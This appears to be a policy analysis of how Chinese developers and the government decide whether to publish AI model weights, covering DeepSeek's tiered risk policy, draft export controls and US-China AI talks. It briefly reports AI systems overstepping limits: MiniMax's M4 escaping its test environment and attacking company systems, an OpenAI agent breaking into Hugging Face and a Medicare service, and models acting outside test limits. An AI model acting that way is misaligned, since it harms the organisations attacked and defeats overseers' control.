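Chinese developers have so far made most release decisions themselves. The government could have blocked the release of the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by law or by other means, but did not. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in them. In late 2026 several companies began to set conditions on their releases, and the commerce ministry drafted export controls that cover some AI models.

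### Why companies publish their best models

A shortage of chips explains much of how Chinese developers and regulators decide which weights to publish, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

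A company with too few chips struggles to serve its customers while it trains its next model, as Moonshot did when it had to stop taking new subscribers for K3. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own hardware, and developers around the world can improve it at no cost to its maker. *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025), by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists using software to make up for hardware as the first step in DeepSeek's approach.

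Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers. Much of the world's AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so switching to other chips is costly. When a strong model's weights are public, Huawei and its competitors can adapt their products to it directly. Liang said that Chinese products were quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

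Trust is another reason to publish weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in a 2025 interview that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API. Li added that a Chinese company has little choice in the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". Customers who distrust servers in China can run the weights on their own hardware.

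The Chinese government sees a diplomatic benefit in publishing weights that developing countries can use. It has promised these countries help with AI in official plans, and 29 countries joined a new Shanghai-based AI organisation in July. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries which adopt free Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. This may be optimistic, since Singapore, for example, builds on American models as well as Chinese ones.

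Despite these reasons, some companies keep models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, doesn't publish the weights of its Doubao models. It already reaches a huge audience through its own apps, so it probably has less to gain than a start-up from the attention that free weights bring. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release everything, while its managers cared more about API revenue.

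None of these motives has much to do with safety, and a company that profits from publishing a model has a reason to judge it harmless. A written policy can limit that temptation if the company sets the conditions for release before it knows which model it will want to publish.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI reported on the shutdown behaviour of V4 Pro, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but for the first time it described models it would not publish.

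The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, mainly large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning that the model makes it easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large numbers of people, or of decision-makers with great influence.
- **Loss of control**, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

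In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may rarely do so.

DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately, so a model already available through the API may still fail the test for publication. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek repeats the tests in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers.

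The testers then compare the model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. They compare them separately for each kind of risk, not by overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the strongest in biology, for example. They use the results to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
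|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without service-side filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, recorded internally, and the committee's approval |

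DeepSeek can pause a model's release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models independent of those that release them. Still, the people who approve a release all work for the company that wants it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that voluntary promises like these will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

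Each new model comes with a card, a document that describes it to users. In the card, DeepSeek has to confirm that it carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain its decision to release. But it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for a top-tier model.

观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the summary had already disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies that social media users had saved. The state-run Global Times still cited the policy on 8 December, so DeepSeek has probably not abandoned it, but it is harder to hold a company to a document it no longer displays.

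### A threshold that moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what its competitors have released. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 50 out of 100 on a hacking test and leaves it unchanged for the rest of the year.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35 | 48 | 50 | L3 |
| April | 40 | 65 | 50 | L2 |
| September | 55 | 80 | 50 | L1 |

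In January, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it finds a safety margin. By April, an American company has released a stronger closed model, so the requirements for DeepSeek's model loosen. In September, a competitor publishes weights that score 55, so DeepSeek can release its own under the ordinary procedure. The model's capabilities haven't changed since January, and an attacker might get less out of it only because defenders have had eight months to fix some of the flaws it can find.

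This has already happened at a significant scale. In AISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. If DeepSeek's testers ranked the models the same way, a new DeepSeek model could score just below K3.1 Pro and be rated L1 for cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic considered a model of that class too dangerous to release to more than about 40 organisations.

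The case for a relative threshold is based on marginal risk, since withholding a model protects hardly anyone when a stronger one is already free to download. A company that kept its models within a fixed limit while its competitors ignored it would lose users without making the world much safer.

But a ranking by ability leaves out the price of running a model. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2 at attacking a simulated company network but far cheaper to run. A model like V4 Pro would be rated L1 when compared with GLM-5.2, even though a criminal could afford almost 40 times as many runs with it on the same budget. The same problem arises when a developer fits an existing ability into a model small enough to run on a home computer.

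Small increases in risk can also add up under the tiers, because each published L2 model becomes the new baseline. DeepSeek seems aware of this, since its assessors have to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The accounts of the policy do not give the level of cumulative contribution that would stop a release.

### What the red-line analysis adds

Unlike the rest of the policy, the red lines apply whatever competitors have on the market. They mark levels of risk that DeepSeek should not reach. DeepSeek took them from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. 观察者网 reports that there are five across the four risk areas.

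Assessors judge each risk by three things: where people will run the model, where the threat comes from, and what the model enables. The earlier version 1.5 of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* identifies the source of the threat as outside attackers in misuse and the model's own behaviour in loss of control. Because the environment counts, a model with a given hacking ability is closer to a red line if people can download it than if they use it through a monitored service.

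DeepSeek requires this red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. In the example, it would have to analyze the model in January and April but not in September. If the model failed in January, DeepSeek could publish it in September without comparing it with the red lines again. The company would still have to run its ordinary assessment, including the tests without filters, but would not need the committee's approval. The fixed limit therefore stops applying when relative risk looks low. DeepSeek could fix this by comparing every model it intends to publish with the red lines, and by treating an earlier failure as binding until something other than a competitor's release has changed.

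Even where the analysis applies, it relies on expert judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek set no numerical limits, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a margin is large enough.

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing them in seven risk areas and sorting the results into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and red means the developer should stop. Every model was in the green or yellow zone, and all were green for hacking. The results date from July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to which zones today's models would fall in.

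Concordia AI has an unusually central role. It helped write the red lines, DeepSeek paid it to assess V4 Pro, and it worked with Z.ai to write the framework by Tse and colleagues. Its findings on V4 Pro were unflattering, which is evidence of its independence. But if the red lines are in the wrong place, several of China's main developers could make the same mistake.

The Chinese government has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is not the source of DeepSeek's red lines. It pairs particular risks with technical countermeasures and recommends a national system for assessing AI safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

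### Publishing a weaker version

In December, MiniMax introduced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, and restricted some capabilities in the public version. It will offer those capabilities separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China, according to the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

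MiniMax had good reason to be cautious. In the company's own tests, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined several flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

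How well the restriction works depends on how MiniMax implemented it, which Ma does not explain in the article. A filter on the company's servers would not apply to copies of the published weights run elsewhere, and a skilled team could probably restore capabilities that MiniMax had trained out of a finished model.

The restriction also limits who can use the full M4 for defence. The approved Chinese institutions can use it to look for flaws in their software, but a bank in Malaysia can't, just as organisations outside Anthropic's Project Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview.

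观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risk of publishing weights. Ma writes that Moonshot also has new restrictions against misuse. These announcements came within a few weeks of each other, which suggests that the industry's attitude is changing. They are much weaker evidence that the published models are safer, because showing that would require outside tests of the weights before and after the change.

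### What the government has said and done

The Chinese government has a security reason to favor open weights. With the weights on their own machines, ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and train it on classified data. A domestic closed model would also keep the data in China, but the company that owns it could cut off the service.

This argument supports giving weights to Chinese users, but not necessarily posting them on Hugging Face, because a developer could give them to a ministry privately. If Beijing came to think a model too dangerous for foreigners, it could limit the weights to domestic users and lose only the commercial and diplomatic benefits of publishing them.

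A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason for officials to be calm: few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This is plausible as an assessment of the danger to China from a rival state, but it is less relevant to the danger from a criminal group that rents a cluster to attack a hospital in a third country.

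At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage "open source and openness". Many commentators concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees. The phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. Xi next said that AI must be kept secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have long insisted on pursuing development and security together, even when the two conflict.

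In April 2025 the website of China's commerce ministry carried a briefing, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), that recommended using open source to spread AI widely. But by July 2026 the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

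#### Scholars' proposals

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would sort models by danger. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to register it with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Developers would generally keep core technology that affects national security closed or open it only within strict limits.

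Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone learn how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose weights could be used to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion would cover GLM-5.2, K3 and probably every strong coding model, since programmers also look for flaws in order to fix them. A workable version would need a way to measure how much a model helps compared with a stated baseline.

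#### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

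The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so K3 and its predecessors would stay available. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. But if the final rules apply that process to the first publication of new weights, the ministry could block a release in advance, a power that America's withdrawn diffusion rule never gave the Commerce Department. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

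Beijing would use this licensing power for its own reasons. An official trying to protect a commercial secret and one trying to prevent an attack on a foreign bank might both refuse to license the same model, or they might disagree about it.

### Is Beijing moving towards tiers, or still undecided?

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a tiered system, in which developers would freely publish basic models, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They point to the scholars' proposals, the ministry's meetings, and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV that explained the idea to the public in late July. They acknowledge that no law set out such a system when they wrote in August.

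Webster, writing four days later, thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will force the decision, though many foreigners expect it to. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, the state watches the large platforms, and the models have some political censorship built in. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to force the decision, but when he wrote, that threat had not yet been enough.

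Other researchers expected that trigger to come soon. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said China might find models with risks like those of Mythos too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Four months later, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Officials may not have known how capable it was, since AISI only reported in December that it matched Mythos 5. But they either did not check the model's capabilities or did not object to its release, and a working security review would have done both.

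Events since August suggest that Cheung and Wang are right about the direction of change. The draft export controls separate a restricted group of technologies from everything else, DeepSeek has its own tiers, and MiniMax is reserving its most dangerous capabilities for domestic institutions. Liu Wei, a researcher quoted in the state-run Global Times, describes the companies' steps as stricter thresholds for frontier models rather than an end to open source. The newspaper would be unlikely to print that if officials strongly disagreed.

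Webster is still right that nobody has defined which models are too dangerous to publish. The export list is a draft, the scholars' levels have no agreed tests, and the companies' limits are voluntary. For now, a Chinese developer with a dangerous model has to weigh the risk itself and guess what the ministry would tolerate.

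## What have governments, labs and scientists agreed across borders?

No international agreement limits which weights a developer may publish. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents. Other governments and some companies have signed voluntary declarations, and several developers, including Chinese ones, have promised to set limits on dangerous models. Few of these commitments deal with open weights.

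### Official talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to have them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was president. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

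The US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but they announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview had come out a month earlier, and its hacking ability worried officials in both countries.

Observers disagreed about how much the Beijing summit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published the view that the summit had given dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington presented the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

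On 21 July, Reuters reported that a formal AI dialogue was planned, according to Asia Times (2026). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the American side, publicly raised the possibility of sanctions over Kimi K3. On 25 July, *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识* (李, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry was willing to carry out what the two countries' leaders had agreed on AI. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights two days later.

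The dialogue began in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York, and their teams discussed AI as part of wider trade talks (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)), which also covered tariffs and chips. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's presidency. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

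#### The two September texts

Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel during the visit of 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own short text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
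| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The eight-point list that the state news agency Xinhua published in Chinese does not mention this agreement and uses the ordinary word for AI (凤凰网's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026)).

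This is probably just a difference in vocabulary. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the American wording literally could argue that an attack using a small open-weight model was not an SI incident.

Neither text on the dialogue mentions open weights or testing models before release. Separately, the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum soon on communication during military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists this agreement and the AI channel among the summit's modest results.

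#### What happened in November

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping humans in command. China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session.

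Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Compliance would be especially hard to check if an army ran an open-weight model on its own computers, since no provider would see how the model was being used.

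China's foreign ministry gave a vaguer account. It said Xi had called for coordination against AI security risks and Trump had called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session. The leaders discussed AI that month, but the published accounts of their meeting describe no exchange of testing methods or discussion of open weights. Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

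An exchange on testing before release would matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't correct weights once they are published. In July, AISI and CAISI published a warning about K3's hacking ability four days before its weights went online. With a working dialogue, American officials could have taken the findings straight to their Chinese counterparts and asked for a delay. China could still have refused, because the September texts don't commit either country to holding back a model.

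### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly when something goes wrong. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments have not published answers to four basic questions:

- which incidents are serious enough to report
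- what a warning should contain
- who sends and receives it
- what the other government should do next

Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. For example, an American company's agent might escape from a test and begin probing a Chinese power company. If China detected it before Washington sent a warning, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the United States had ordered the probing. Such escapes have happened in both countries. In 2026, testers found models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot acting outside the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

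The channel suits incidents like these because the developer can see what its model is doing. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could identify the agent as its own and pause parts of its testing. The American government could then have told a foreign government what had happened and whether it had stopped.

The arrangement is poorly suited to open-weight models. Bessent described a channel for a country to warn of serious incidents involving its own models. If the DeepSeek model used against South Korean banks in September and October was a private copy, China had nothing to report. The texts also don't specify whether a model still counts as China's after someone else has downloaded and changed it.

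South Korean investigators and the American company CrowdStrike were better placed to give a warning, but South Korea is not part of the channel. Other countries may hear about incidents late. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia's government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

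The agreement also leaves out discoveries made before any attack. If researchers found that a model already on Hugging Face could break into a common type of hospital system, an early warning would give defenders time to fix the system. But officials might not call the discovery an incident, because nobody has been hurt yet.

Bessent's diplomacy seems to contradict Trump's public statements, and Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public position and what it does in private. On the morning of the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These positions can be reconciled,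 because a government can promise to report accidents without accepting any limit on what its companies build or publish. But they suggest that Washington does not currently want the incident channel to grow into an agreement on model release.

### Wider international bodies

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched this body in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times counts 28 partner nations, probably because it leaves out China. Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Open-weight models suit that purpose because China can offer them to members without building data centres there or giving them accounts on a Chinese service.

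Members have not publicly committed to testing models before release or withholding dangerous ones. The organisation could still matter for safety because its members are among the countries most likely to adopt Chinese models. For example, they could ask China for test results in their own languages or for early notice of a release. But a body created to spread AI has little reason to become a forum for agreeing restrictions on it.

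#### The United Nations

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi held talks at the White House. The session was a briefing and created no obligations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries start with narrow agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

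Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argued for open models, citing his company's use of one to investigate the July breach. He thinks it is more dangerous for a few companies and countries to control powerful AI than the technology itself is.

Open weights are hard to fit into even an agreement as narrow as Amodei's first step. Every country could promise not to use AI to make biological weapons and still let its developers publish a model that helps someone else make them. To address this, the agreement would have to cover what developers release as well as what governments do with AI.

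On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments would still have to decide whether the framework covered published weights. The United States is unlikely to accept such oversight soon. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he repeated his opposition to global rules.

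#### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

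The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Its promise of outside testing could help with open-weight models if signatories had the testing done before releasing a model's weights, but the words "where appropriate" leave that decision to them. Because China did not sign, the declaration has little effect on most of the strongest open-weight models.

### What companies promised and what they published

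Some Chinese developers have made international promises directly. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, including two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

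On paper, the commitments cover open-weight models, since publishing weights is a way of deploying a model. But they mention weights mainly as secrets to protect from theft, and they don't commit signatories to a stricter limit for publishing weights than for selling access.

None of the three Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by the deadline. Several Western signatories had, including Meta, whose February 2025 framework defined a class of models too dangerous to release. Z.ai later worked with Concordia AI on the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues, published in 2026. If that framework counts towards the Seoul commitments, it was more than a year late. It addresses the problem of publishing model weights much more directly than the commitments do.

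In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese trade group, published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, be more open about how their models work and support safety research. The commitments did not require them to name a level of danger at which they would stop, or to publish a safety framework by a certain date.

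DeepSeek went further two years later with its policy on withholding weights. The delay makes it hard to judge what the earlier commitments achieved. The company may have needed the two years to build up its testing, or it may have acted because of events in 2026, such as the attacks on South Korean banks.

The Seoul commitments are more precise, since outsiders could check whether a company had published its framework on time, but the Chinese commitments cover more of the important open-weight developers. Both are voluntary and carry no penalty for companies that break them. Z.ai and MiniMax continued to publish capable models after missing the Seoul deadline.

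### Scientists' talks and joint testing

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more specific limits than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings between leading researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. The first took place in Britain in October 2023, with later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

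Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to develop ways to verify safety claims. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt mainly with models that deceive people and escape their control.

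Those red lines apply whether or not a developer publishes the weights, but publication makes it harder to respond if a model crosses one. The red line on cyberattacks already needs attention because Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes broke into a simulated company network on its own in AISI's tests. That does not prove it could cause serious harm in a real attack.

Scientists can give officials definitions to work with, though they can't bind their governments or employers. DeepSeek's four risk areas overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, but it's hard to tell how much the scientists' dialogues contributed, because Western companies and Chinese research institutes were writing similar lists at the same time.

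Researchers from both countries also helped write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which identifies research that competitors could share because everyone benefits from it. Such research could include methods for checking whether a model's safeguards survive retraining.

Joint testing by governments has made less progress. China is not a member of the international network of government testers founded in 2024. In 2025 it set up its own association of research institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to represent it abroad. The American and Chinese governments are not publicly known to have tested a model together.

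Before a release, foreign testers depend on the developer for access, and AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3. Publishing the weights solves much of this problem because testers no longer need the developer's help. But governments and developers would gain most from cooperating in the weeks before release, when a bad result could still delay it.

### What stands in the way

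Expectations for the September summit were low even among people who wanted it to succeed. Dylan Welch, writing for the German Marshall Fund, points out that the United States and China have different priorities, politics and business models. The difference in business models matters particularly for open weights, because a limit on publishing them would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

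#### The dispute over distillation

Companies often distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger model's answers. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing products.

Before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

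At talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This disagreement matters for safety. If distillation explains most of the progress, stopping it would make open-weight models lag further behind the closed frontier and give defenders more time. A crackdown would give defenders a few extra weeks at most, and damage the talks, if distillation explains only a little. The capability lag alone doesn't show how much distillation contributes, because Chinese developers would also trail by some months if they were making the same discoveries on their own, but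 later.

American companies have more to lose when a competitor distils one of their closed models and publishes the weights, because anyone can then download whatever abilities the competitor copied. If the competitor keeps the result to itself, the original developer has only one more rival.

The accusations also discourage both sides from sharing information. An American lab that thinks Moonshot copied its model will not want to show Moonshot how it tests for dangerous abilities. A Chinese company facing possible sanctions has good reason not to tell foreign testers how it trained its model, even if they need to know this to judge the model's risks.

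#### Export controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The new measures cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

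Bessent sees no conflict between the controls and the talks. He argues that keeping American labs ahead is the country's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which criminals already use in cyberattacks. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”*, 2026). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times think more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

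The chip controls may also encourage the releases that worry American officials, since the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish weights. But the shortage also makes it harder for those companies to train a dangerous model, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. If American negotiators asked China to limit publication, China could reasonably ask for more chips in return. Roytburg reports that loosening the controls was already one of Xi's main requests in September.

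#### Fear of helping a rival

Safety information can have military uses. A report explaining how an agent escaped from its test environment might help another lab contain its own agents, but it could also help an intelligence service design one that escapes. Both governments therefore have reason to withhold some of what they know.

Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues that the talks serve national security even if they produce no agreement. She told an Asia Society audience in July that they give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington but not for persuading Beijing, because she also mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities, which would give a Chinese official who read her remarks reason to reveal less.

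Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this. The governments could, for example, compare how they measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests without sharing the requests. Open-weight models suit this exercise because American and Chinese testers could download the same file and compare results without either country revealing a secret model.

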